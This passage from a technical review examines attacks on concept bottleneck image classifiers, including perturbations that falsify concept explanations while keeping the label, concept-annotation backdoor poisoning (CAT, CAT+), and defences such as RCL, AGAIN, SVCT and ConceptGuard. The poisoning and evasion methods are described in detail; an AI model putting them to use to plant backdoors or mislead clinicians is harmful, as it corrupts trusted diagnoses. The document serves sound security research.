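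The available comparisons don't show a consistent link between leakage and vulnerability to attack. *Measuring What Matters* reported higher leakage scores for CEMs and ProbCBMs than for an ordinary CBM. But in Raman and colleagues' test on artificial shapes, PGD outside the relevant region moved the concept scores of CEMs and ProbCBMs less, by 0.72 and 0.64 compared with 1.00 for a seven-layer CBM. The two studies used different data, and the attack targeted concepts rather than labels. A proper test could take pairs of models with the same design and accuracy but different amounts of leakage, like those of Parisini and colleagues, and attack both with the same perturbation budget.

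## Image changes that alter the concepts but leave the label unchanged

Sinha and colleagues show how an unchanged label can hide harm, using the example of a hospital that grades knee arthritis from X-rays with a CBM. An attacker adds faint noise to one X-ray, which raises the score for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone to a very high value but leaves the severity grade unchanged. A doctor who finds the grade plausible has no reason to suspect the rest of the output, and may prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for spurs that don't exist. A safeguard that monitors only the grades would also miss the attack.

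### What the attacker optimises

As before, $g(x)$ is the list of concept scores for image $x$, and $f(g(x))$ gives the total for each label. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;G\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le b,\quad\arg\max f(g(x+\delta))=\arg\max f(g(x))$$

Here $G$ measures how much the explanation changes. The condition on $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ keeps every pixel change within the budget $b$, and the condition on $\arg\max$ requires the original label to keep the highest total.

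Sinha and colleagues define three goals. A yes-or-no concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5.

- An *erasure attack* pushes a present concept below 0.5.
- An *introduction attack* pushes absent concepts above 0.5.
- A *confounding attack* does both at once.

If $P$ is the set of present concepts the attacker wants to remove and $A$ the set of absent ones to add, the confounding attack maximises

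$$G=\sum_{j\in P}\mathbb{1}\{g_j(x+\delta)<0.5\}+\sum_{j\in A}\mathbb{1}\{g_j(x+\delta)\ge0.5\}$$

An erasure attack uses only the sum over $P$, and an introduction attack only the sum over $A$.

Gradient steps can't maximise these counts directly, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the count the same, which makes the gradient zero. The attacks instead raise or lower the scores themselves, and add a term that rewards a high total for the original label. The search stops when the label changes or the budget runs out.

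### Why many explanations fit one label

Take a CBM with two concepts, "black wing" ($c_1$) and "curved beak" ($c_2$), and two species. Suppose the first species leads the second by

$$2c_1+2c_2-1.6$$

A photograph that scores 0.9 for "black wing" and 0.1 for "curved beak" gives the first species a lead of 0.4, so the model predicts that species. If an attacker swaps the two scores, the lead and the label stay the same, but both concepts in the explanation are now wrong. Erasing "black wing" alone would have changed the label, because scores of 0.1 and 0.1 give a lead of −1.2. Introducing "curved beak" alone would have preserved the label, with a lead of 2.0. The model predicts the first species for 68% of the possible pairs of scores.

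Larger models allow even more concept changes that keep the label the same. The 112 yes-or-no concepts for CUB have about $5\times10^{33}$ possible combinations but only 200 labels, so many combinations must share a label. The knee model computes one grade from ten concept values, so for any X-ray the values can shift slightly in nine independent directions without changing the grade.

An attacker can use these alternative lists only if changing pixels can produce them. Sinha and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to gaps in the training data. No dataset contains black-winged birds of every size and shape, and the concept predictor is easy to manipulate on the missing combinations. The gaps are especially wide on CUB because, with species-level concept labels, the training data includes at most 200 of the possible lists.

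An attacker can more easily alter a concept without changing the label when the label hardly depends on that concept. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to reverse chosen concepts in artificial bird pictures. The number of reversed concepts was a poor predictor of whether a CBM's label would change, and the change in the CBM's own concept scores was a better one. They explain that the model relies mainly on the concepts relevant to its task and largely ignores the rest. A reader may take the ignored concepts just as seriously as the ones the model uses.

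Making the label more tolerant of concept errors helps when the concept predictor makes ordinary mistakes, but it may also let an attacker falsify more concepts before the label changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) moved concept scores to random values on the wrong side of 0.5. Labels were then more accurate when computed by comparing the whole list of scores with a typical list for each class than when computed from a weighted sum. A weighted sum can give the wrong label because of one heavily weighted concept, while the comparison depends on the overall match.

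### How often the attacks succeed

Sinha and colleagues attacked CBMs trained on CUB, the knee X-rays and ConceptMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten of these name the digit, such as "is a 4", and the other two indicate whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. The team drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those with a wrong label or poor concept predictions. The results are averages over three training runs.

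The erasure attack targeted each present concept separately, and its score was the number of concepts removed. Knee concepts are graded, so for them a change of more than 2 counted as a success. The score for introduction was the number of new concepts divided by the number originally present, which can exceed 100%. The score for confounding was the Jaccard similarity between the lists of concepts before and after the attack, which is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. A value of 1 means that the explanation hasn't changed.

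| Attack and dataset | Joint training | Sequential training | Joint, attack ignores concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, ConceptMNIST | 67% | 44% | 4% |
| Erasure, CUB | 66% | 56% | 1% |
| Erasure, knee | 62% | 54% | 0% |
| Introduction, ConceptMNIST | 114% | 71% | 53% |
| Introduction, CUB | 33% | 30% | 8% |
| Confounding, ConceptMNIST (similarity) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Confounding, CUB (similarity) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
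| Confounding, knee (average change) | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

The attacks erased more than half of the targeted concepts in most settings. An attack that didn't use the concept scores erased almost none, so adding noise doesn't by itself explain the erasures.

Confounding on CUB did the most damage. In the joint model, the attack left 31% of the original concepts in place and added new ones equal to 13% of the original number. The model would still give a birdwatcher the right species, but with a largely wrong description.

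The ConceptMNIST result is less worrying than the figure of 114% makes it seem. Each digit has only two or three present concepts, so the attack added about two or three more. Nearly all the absent concepts name other digits, so the explanation would list a 4 as also being, for example, a 7, and anyone reading it would notice the error.

On the knee X-rays, moving one concept was much easier than moving all ten. The confounding attack changed the joint model's concepts by 0.57 on average, about the same as that model's ordinary concept error (0.58). The grade is a continuous number, so it can't stay exactly the same. The attack penalises changes in the grade, but the results don't include how much the grade changed.

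### How visible is the noise?

Larger budgets made the attacks stronger. For the joint model on CUB, the erasure rate rose from 65% at a budget of 0.2 to 99% at 0.4. On the knee X-rays, it rose from 62% at a budget of 10 to 74% at 20, and on ConceptMNIST, from 53% at 10 to 70% at 50.

The units of these budgets are unclear. Sinha and colleagues write the attacker's problem with pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.2 is more than six times the common budget of 8/255, and a budget of 10 imposes no limit. On a scale from 0 to 255, 0.2 would be less than one brightness step.

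The step sizes don't establish what scale the budget uses. The erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can't change any pixel value by more than 0.1. If the budget used the same scale, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would make no difference, yet the success rate rose by 34 points. The experiments therefore show that the attacks work, but not whether they work with noise as faint as in the Head on Stomach experiment. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the changes become easier to see at higher budgets.

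### Does joint training make concepts easier to attack?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that jointly trained concepts are more vulnerable than sequentially trained ones. The difference is clear on ConceptMNIST and smaller on CUB, where the joint model still did worse under all three attacks. Its erasure rate on CUB was 66 ± 7%, compared with 56 ± 4% for the sequential model. The introduction rates, 33 ± 5% and 30 ± 4%, differ by less than the variation between training runs. Under the confounding attack on the knee X-rays, however, the sequential model's concepts moved almost twice as far as the joint model's.

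They say the difference arises because joint training makes concepts more likely to correlate spuriously with the label. They don't measure this correlation, and it isn't obvious that it would help the attacker. An explanation attack has to keep the label the same, but if a concept score and the label depend on the same image features, changing the score should tend to change the label too.

A simpler explanation is that the joint model had learned its concepts less well. In joint training on CUB, concept errors had a weight of only 0.001, a tenth of the $\lambda$ in Koh and colleagues' joint model described earlier. The joint model got 13% of concepts wrong, compared with 7% for the sequential model. Because concept errors counted for so little in training, more scores may lie close to 0.5, where a small change flips them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing joint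 and sequential models whose concept scores are equally accurate and equally far from the threshold.

### Robust Concept Learning

Sinha and colleagues propose a defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), that combines a new training schedule with adversarial training aimed at concepts. In the first half of training, the label layer stays frozen and only the concept predictor learns. In the second half, both learn at a lower learning rate. This schedule is meant to give the concepts a sound start before the label can influence them.

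For each training image $x$ with true concepts $c$, RCL also searches for a perturbed copy $\tilde{x}$ that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible. It repeats the step

$$\tilde{x}\leftarrow\tilde{x}+a\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\,\ell\big(g(\tilde{x}),c\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the concept error and $a$ the step size. The network then trains on the label error, the concept error on the original image and the concept error on the perturbed copy. This is closer to the attacks than ordinary adversarial training, which protects the label. However, the pseudocode in the appendix uses the label error on the perturbed copy instead, so it is uncertain which version produced the results.

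| Result | Joint | Half-frozen schedule only | Joint with adversarial examples | Both (full RCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts erased, ConceptMNIST | 67% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| Concepts erased, CUB | 66% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Concepts erased, knee | 62% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
| Similarity after confounding, CUB | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label error without attack, CUB | 19% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
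| Concept error without attack, CUB | 13% | 11% | 19% | 18% |
| Grade error without attack, knee | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Most of the protection comes from the adversarial examples, and the schedule adds a little more. At the largest budget on CUB, the erasure rate was 36% with full RCL, compared with 99% for the joint model. But the explanations were far from stable, since the confounding attack removed 39% of the concepts at the smallest budget.

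On the birds, full RCL adds 9 points to the joint model's label error and makes the concepts less accurate even without an attack. A user would therefore accept more mistakes on ordinary photographs in exchange for fewer on manipulated ones. The appendix describes the errors of ordinary and defended models as similar, which is true of the digits but not of the birds.

RCL's benefit against introduction attacks on CUB is uncertain. In the main results, full RCL has an introduction rate of 23%, worse than the 13% for joint training with adversarial examples. The appendix gives 7% at the same budget and only 14% at the largest one, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

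In the knee experiments, full RCL reduced the average change under confounding from 0.57 to 0.0019, a factor of 300. Adversarial training can sometimes make gradients useless to the attacker without making the network much more stable, and a reduction this large is a reason to check for that. All the attacks in these experiments rely on the defended model's gradients, so attacks that don't would be a good test.

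Later designs might be more stable without special training. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list ten kinds of CBM and mark only two as robust to perturbations, the CEM and a later variant of it. Raman and colleagues' results only partly support these ratings. Their perturbations moved a CEM's scores by 0.72 on average, enough to reverse most answers. The ProbCBM's scores moved less, but Sinha and Zhang don't mark it as robust.

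### Checking the concepts against rules

Adversarial training prepares a network for the kinds of perturbation used in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, argue that nobody can anticipate every kind of perturbation, so a model should check its explanation each time it is used. Their network, AGAIN, stores logical rules about which concepts and labels go together and which exclude each other. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the rule is.

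Let $S$ be the total weight of the rules that an explanation satisfies, and $S_{\max}$ the highest total that any list of concepts could reach for the predicted label. With the common terms cancelled, AGAIN accepts the explanation if

$$e^{S-S_{\max}}>\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a chosen strictness between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts "dog" and has two rules of weight 1, that dogs have fur and that dogs don't have wings. If an attack introduces "wings" and leaves "fur", then $S=1$, $S_{\max}=2$ and the left side is about 0.37. With $\theta=0.5$, AGAIN rejects the explanation. It then changes concept values so that more of the rules hold, and recomputes the label from the repaired list.

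Li and colleagues report that AGAIN's explanations were more comprehensible than those of earlier CBMs on three datasets, including CUB. The check can be run without knowing how the attacker produced the noise, but it can only detect contradictions. If a sparrow could have either a brown or a grey wing, the rules can't detect an attacker swapping one for the other. An attacker who knows the rules could also search for false concepts that satisfy them. AGAIN also assumes that the predicted label is unaffected. That holds for explanation attacks, but after a successful prediction attack, the rules would shift the concepts towards the wrong label.

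### Concepts without human annotations

Label-free CBMs, which take their concepts from a language model, can use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to help score them. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, tested how stable such scores are on four kinds of medical image. They attacked each model with ten steps of PGD and measured the change in the list of concept scores $c$ as

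$$\frac{\lVert c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

The paper's own model, SVCT, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This is meant to also remove the attacker's noise before the model computes the concepts. The table gives results for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

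| Images | Concept change, label-free CBM | Concept change, SVCT | Accuracy under attack, label-free CBM | Accuracy under attack, SVCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.37 | 0.16 | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| Lung scans (Covid-19) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| Blood cells | 0.63 | 0.44 | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| Retinal scans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 91.9% | 98.7% |

The label-free CBM classified more than 90% of the attacked skin and retinal images correctly, but its concept scores changed by more than a third. SVCT helped a lot on skin lesions but hardly at all on lung scans. It kept its accuracy on clean images, unlike RCL on CUB. Hu and colleagues don't describe an attack that targets the concepts while holding the label fixed, so such an attack may be able to change the concept scores more.

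They also prove that with enough random noise, the most important concepts stay largely the same and the label doesn't change. One of the theorem's conditions requires the total Euclidean size $R$ of the attacker's change to satisfy

$$R<\sigma\sqrt{2\gamma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of random noise and $\gamma$ limits how far the predicted probabilities may shift. The experiments use $\sigma=8/255$. For a model that is 99.5% confident in its label, $\gamma$ can be about 2, which gives $R<0.063$. The total change of 12.2 that an 8/255 budget allows on a 224 × 224 photograph is nearly 200 times as large. If the random noise applies to pixels, the proof therefore says almost nothing about the attacks in the table.

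SVCT's concepts may not explain its labels either. The final layer receives both the concept scores and the image features $h$ from which it computes them. The concept scores are a linear function $Wh$, so the label totals are

$$Ah+BWh=(A+BW)h$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the weights for the features and the concepts. The same totals could come from the image features alone. SVCT's high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter to its predictions, and a stable list of concepts could accompany a label that depends mostly on something else.

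CLIP's concept scores can be wrong even without an attack. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a given concept. On CUB, the two groups had almost identical average scores. Across the paper's datasets, CLIP failed to separate them 40% to 50% of the time, often scoring the image without the concept higher. The scores evidently depended more on the class than on whether the concept was visible.

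A CBM built on such scores could look robust merely because a score that follows the class may barely change while the class stays the same. The usual measures would also count some improvements as damage. If CLIP assigns a high score to "curved beak" when the photograph doesn't show one, an erasure attack that removes the concept from the explanation makes the explanation more accurate.

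## Backdoors planted in the concept labels of a training set

A CBM learns its concepts from annotations, which often come from crowdsourced workers or public checklists. An attacker who supplies some of these annotations can plant a backdoor without changing any photographs. *CAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) introduced the first attack of this kind, the concept-level backdoor attack (CAT). *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later added a test in which the trigger reaches the model through an image.

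Baniecki and Biecek overlooked this work when they recommended CBMs for secure applications in March 2025. The only attacks on CBMs in their survey of earlier research are input perturbations.

### How CAT poisons a dataset

The attacker can read the whole training set but alters only a fraction of it, called the poisoning rate. They need no control over the network's design or the training run. They choose a target label $t$ and a set of trigger concepts, then pick random examples of other classes. In each one, they set the trigger concepts to fixed values and replace the label:

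$$(x,\,c,\,y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\,c',\,t)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $c$ its true list of concepts, $c'$ the altered list and $y$ the true label. Suppose the target is the clay-coloured sparrow and the trigger includes "orange leg" and "spotted belly". The attacker would then annotate a photograph of a crow as having orange legs and a spotted belly, and label it "clay-coloured sparrow". After training, the CBM should still classify ordinary birds correctly but predict the sparrow whenever the trigger values appear together.

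CAT chooses concepts that matter little for the target label. The attacker fits a logistic regression to separate all examples of the target class from an equal number of other examples, using only their concept labels. The concepts with weights closest to zero become the trigger. Lai and colleagues reason that people and models are less sensitive to changes in these concepts. If most concepts in the dataset are usually absent, CAT sets the whole trigger to 1, and if most are usually present, it sets the trigger to 0. Few ordinary examples have that combination, so the CBM can learn the false rule without making many mistakes on clean data.

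Independent training keeps a CBM's label layer from learning a hidden code through leakage, but it might make this backdoor easier to plant, because the label layer learns directly from the false annotations. In joint training, which Lai and colleagues use, the label layer receives predicted scores instead. Nothing in the crow photograph shows orange legs, so these scores contain the trigger only if the concept predictor memorises the poisoned photographs. A large network can probably memorise a few hundred of them. The experiments don't compare the two training methods.

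### Choosing the trigger one concept at a time

An extended version, CAT+, builds the trigger step by step. At each step, it tries setting every remaining concept to 0 or to 1 and computes

$$Z=\frac{p-p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)/p}$$

where $p_0$ is the target class's share of the whole dataset. The definition of $p$ is loose, but it is most naturally read as the target's share of the examples with the chosen concept value. CAT+ adds the concept and value with the highest $Z$ to the trigger, applies the change to the data and repeats the process until the trigger is large enough.

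If the target is one of 200 equally common species, $p_0$ is 0.005. If the target makes up 2% of the birds with spotted bellies, $Z$ is about 0.06. If it makes up 5% of the birds with orange legs, $Z$ is about 0.45, so CAT+ would select orange legs. Selecting 20 concepts this way took just under 30 seconds on CUB, compared with about two seconds for CAT.

CAT therefore builds its trigger from concepts that are weak predictors of the target class, while CAT+ favours concept values that are already associated with that class.

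### Writing the trigger into the concept scores

The main experiments used CUB and Animals with Attributes (AwA), a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 yes-or-no properties. The trigger was 20 of the 116 concepts on CUB and 17 of the 85 on AwA. Lai and colleagues took test photographs from outside the target class, computed their concept scores, overwrote the trigger concepts and passed the altered scores to the label layer. The success rate is the share of these photographs that received the target label. Without poisoning, accuracy was 80.7% on CUB and 84.7% on AwA.

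| Dataset and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, random concepts | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 2% | 80.3% | 0.4% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| CUB, 5% | 78.8% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| CUB, 10% | 75.5% | 5.8% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| AwA, 2% | 82.9% | 1.6% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| AwA, 5% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| AwA, 10% | 77.0% | 9.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

At a poisoning rate of 2%, the CUB model lost almost no accuracy, and CAT+ still succeeded on more than three quarters of the photographs. The attack succeeded less often when the trigger contained fewer concepts. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CUB, CAT+ succeeded 42.5% of the time with five concepts in the trigger and 26.7% with two.

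All these results are for one target class per dataset, and the success rate depends heavily on which class is chosen. Lai and colleagues repeated the CUB attack at 10% for 50 target species. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.1%, with a median of about 23%. CAT had a higher median, about 33%, but a slightly lower average (31% compared with 34%), so CAT+ isn't clearly the stronger attack across these targets. The 93.0% in the table is the second-highest CAT+ result among the 50.

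CAT+'s trigger might also succeed some of the time without a backdoor. CAT+ favours values associated with the target species, so overwriting 20 concept scores with them makes the full set of scores more typical of that species. A clean CBM might then predict the target label too. The lowest reported poisoning rate is 1%, at which CAT+ already succeeded 57.7% of the time on CUB. Testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model would show how much of that success comes from poisoning.

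This test assumes unusual access, because a user normally supplies an image, not concept scores. An attacker who can overwrite the scores, as a birdwatcher does when correcting them, could probably get the target label from an untampered CBM by entering a typical list for that species. With the backdoor, they need to change only 20 scores. The result applies most directly to systems that receive their concepts from outside, such as a diagnostic program that reads a checklist filled in by hand. For an ordinary image classifier, it shows that the label layer has learned the false rule, but an attacker still needs a way to produce the trigger.

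### Producing the trigger with an image

Lai and colleagues provide one such way with Image2Trigger_c, a network that alters photographs. They trained it to make the poisoned CBM predict the trigger values while keeping each altered photograph close to the original. When they gave the altered CUB test photographs to the whole CBM, without editing its concept scores, it predicted the target label for 53.3% of them.

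The changes were fairly small. Their average signal-to-noise ratio was 32.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. This is similar to the usual budget of 8/255, although Image2Trigger_c has no fixed limit for individual pixels. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, but they list image similarity as a current limitation in one caption.

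Beyond poisoning the training data, this attack requires the attacker to obtain the finished model or a close copy to train Image2Trigger_c, and to control the image that the model receives. An attacker who has the finished model and controls the image could use PGD to attack the label directly, without poisoning anything. The paper reports no comparison with a clean CBM, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor helps.

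The 53.3% also comes from the strongest setting, which combined a 10% poisoning rate with a target species for which writing in the trigger worked 93.0% of the time. If the image route were equally efficient for other species, the median success rate would be only about 13%. The attack is therefore possible against a deployed model, but the high figures from the first test don't describe the risk to a model that accepts only images.

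Baniecki and Biecek argue that named concepts make backdoors easier to discover, which is more plausible here than the attack's success suggests. The trigger works by changing concept scores, so its effect appears in the explanation, although a user may overlook it if the trigger sets concepts to "absent".

### Finding the poisoned examples

To test whether people could find the poisoned data, Lai and colleagues gave three computer vision experts 60 lists of concepts, half of them poisoned. The experts were right 48% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. One marked almost every list as poisoned and another marked almost none. One expert complained that many of the annotations were wrong anyway. The annotations were noisy partly because the experiment kept each photograph's own annotations instead of using Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species.

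However, the instructions told the experts not to rely on the images or the labels. A real auditor would have both and would see crows labelled as sparrows. GPT-4 Vision, an early image-reading language model, did receive the images and also did no better than guessing. But one old model failing with a short prompt is weak evidence that a careful person would fail.

Counting the labels would reveal the attack on CUB. Each of the 200 species accounts for about 0.5% of the photographs, so examples falsely labelled as the target species outnumber the genuine ones by about ten to one at a poisoning rate of 5%, and by four to one even at 2%. On AwA, which has 50 classes, a 5% rate adds two and a half times as many examples as the average class contains. An attacker could hide more easily in a dataset with fewer and larger classes.

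Neural Cleanse, an existing defence, did not find the backdoor. For each label, it searches for the smallest pixel pattern that makes the model predict that label, then flags labels whose pattern is unusually small. It flagged species 16 and 44, but the real target was species 0. This failure isn't surprising, because CAT never adds a pixel pattern to the training images. The failure is little evidence of how well checks that examine the annotations would work.

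### ConceptGuard: letting groups of concepts vote

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding the Gate*, proposed a defence called ConceptGuard. It limits how much of the trigger any one classifier can see, in four steps:

1. Write each concept as a short text, such as "Bill shape is dagger", and convert the text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording or meaning.
2. Sort the concepts into $m$ groups so that similar texts end up together.
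3. Train a separate CBM on each group, using all the photographs and labels but only that group's concepts.
4. Predict the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the label with the lowest number wins.

A trigger of $k$ concepts can appear in at most $k$ groups. In the worst case, each affected group switches its vote from the correct label to the same rival, which reduces the lead by two votes. If $N_y$ groups vote for label $y$ and $N_l$ for label $l$, the prediction $y$ is therefore safe as long as

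$$k\le\frac{N_y-\max_{l\ne y}\big(N_l+\mathbb{1}\{l<y\}\big)}{2}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{l<y\}$ adds 1 for rivals that would win a tie. Suppose eight of ten groups vote for the correct species and one votes for a rival with a lower number. The formula gives $k\le3$. If three groups switch to the rival, the correct species still wins 5 to 4, but a fourth switch would reverse the result.

This guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments. ConceptGuard used four groups on CUB, where the trigger had 20 concepts, and six on AwA, where it had 17. With four groups, even a unanimous vote is safe against at most two trigger concepts, and against only one if the target class has the lower number and so wins a 2–2 tie. Lai and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of test examples that are both classified correctly and protected, but report no values for it.

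CAT also breaks the proof's assumption that poisoning doesn't affect groups without trigger concepts. Every group's CBM trains on the same class labels, including the false ones, so a group with no trigger concept would still learn from crows labelled as sparrows. The assumption holds if the attacker poisons only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The proof covers triggers written into the concept list but not altered images, which could change the scores in every group.

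In practice, ConceptGuard often stops attacks well beyond those its guarantee covers. The table shows the attacks' success rates at a poisoning rate of 5%. The results for one group are those without a defence.

| Groups | CUB, CAT | CUB, CAT+ | AwA, CAT | AwA, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 89.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 5.4% |
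| 5 | 26.0% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 23.8% | 20.1% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

With four groups, each CBM sees on average only five of the 20 trigger concepts on CUB. Small triggers are much weaker, which probably explains most of the protection. The defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy. On CUB with CAT poisoning, accuracy was 78.8% with four groups and 78.0% without the defence. With no attack, voting raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.0%. The main drawback is training time, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

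The protection is unreliable, though. On AwA, four groups gave no protection against CAT, and five gave none against CAT+. The outcome may depend on how the grouping happens to split the trigger. Heavier poisoning also weakened the defence. At a 10% poisoning rate on CUB, four groups reduced CAT+'s success from 92.4% to 34.2%, and CAT's from 60.5% to 38.5%.

Lai and colleagues also report large reductions for 13 other target species, but some of the undefended figures look wrong. For species 48, they give CAT+ a success rate of 95.1% without the defence and 22.1% with it. In the paper on the attack, the undefended rate for species 48 is 4.5%, and 95.1% is the rate for species 52. If 4.5% is correct, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

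None of these experiments includes an attacker who adapts to ConceptGuard. ConceptGuard groups concepts using only their text, so an attacker who knows the method could reproduce the groups and spread the most effective trigger concepts across a majority of them.

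## Whether a concept bottleneck makes the predicted label harder to change

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that CBMs are inherently harder to fool than ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite view, that a concept layer gives attackers something new to attack, and cite Sinha and colleagues, who found concept scores easy to manipulate. The two findings are compatible because Rasheed and colleagues counted wrong labels after prediction attacks, while Sinha and colleagues changed the concepts and tried to keep the label. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also note that the two studies address different problems. The evidence about labels alone is also mixed.

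### The bottleneck as a filter

Rasheed and colleagues expected a bottleneck to filter out much of an attacker's noise before the label layer, if the concepts keep what matters for the label and discard the rest. They trained a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and a standard network on CUB and ConceptMNIST, and attacked the labels with PGD. On CUB, the most robust network depended on the attack budget and the training.

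| Test on CUB | Most accurate network |
|---|---|
| No attack | Standard |
| PGD, budget 0.0005 to 0.001 | Standard |
| PGD, budget 0.005 | Sequential CBM, 10.7 points ahead of the standard network and 9.0 ahead of the joint CBM |
| PGD after adversarial training | Standard, about 9 points ahead |
| Two other attacks after adversarial training | Standard |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. On ConceptMNIST, the sequential CBM led the standard network by 3.7 points at budgets above 0.1, but with adversarial training the standard network was again slightly ahead. The joint CBM's accuracy under attack did not steadily rise or fall as more concepts were added to the digits.

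Rasheed and colleagues gave all three networks identical layers, including the one that reduces each CUB photograph to 112 numbers, so that reduction can't explain these results. The networks differ only in their training, which doesn't tie the 112 numbers to named concepts in the standard network.

The formal argument has the same gap. It measures vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

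$$\nabla_x f(g(x))=\nabla_x g(x)\,\nabla_c f(c)$$

Rasheed and colleagues expect the product to be smaller in a CBM. But the same formula describes their standard network, and they don't prove that concept training shrinks either factor. They also try to measure the discarded information as $H(Y|X,C)-H(Y|X)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ given the image $X$, with or without the concepts $C$. Since the network computes $C$ from $X$, $C$ adds no information once $X$ is known, so the difference is always zero.

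Concept training might still help in another way, by pushing the network towards features that noise disturbs less, since it has 112 concept targets to predict. Alternatively, the sequential CBM's gradients may be less useful to PGD, which would make the model look more robust than it is. The experiment can't separate these explanations because PGD was the only attack used on the networks without adversarial training.

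### Changing the bird instead of the pixels

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used generated images to try to reconcile the conflicting claims. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture, and small changes to the code vary the picture smoothly. Zhang and colleagues also inserted a concept layer into the middle of the generator. For each concept, the layer holds one number for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two before the generator finishes the picture reverses the concept, which might change the colour of a bird's wing.

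The study used 15 concepts for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes. For each dataset, it compared a standard ResNet-50 with a *post-hoc CBM*, which adds a concept layer and a label layer to a pretrained encoder without changing it. Both classifiers used the same encoder, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added layers. It doesn't test whether learning concepts from the start would make the encoder more robust.

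Because generated birds have no true species, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared prediction as the correct label. Both classifiers therefore start at 100% accuracy, even if they make the same mistake. Many of the excluded pictures probably lie near a boundary between species. The results measure how stable an agreed prediction is, which may differ from how often each classifier would be right about real birds under attack.

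The table shows how often the predicted label changed on CUB. The last column gives p-values corrected for the number of tests.

| Change to the generated picture | Standard network | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, size 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
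| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| One concept reversed | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| Two concepts reversed | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| Five concepts reversed | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| Ten concepts reversed | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its label slightly more often in every row. Before correction, all nine differences had p-values below 0.05. Because running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. After this correction, only the difference for five reversed concepts remained significant.

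Even that result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The five measurements behind each test came from random, possibly overlapping subsets of 200 pictures, so they vary less than five independent samples would. They also don't measure how much retraining the classifiers would change the results. The consistent direction suggests that this CBM has a small disadvantage on these pictures, of at most about 4 percentage points.

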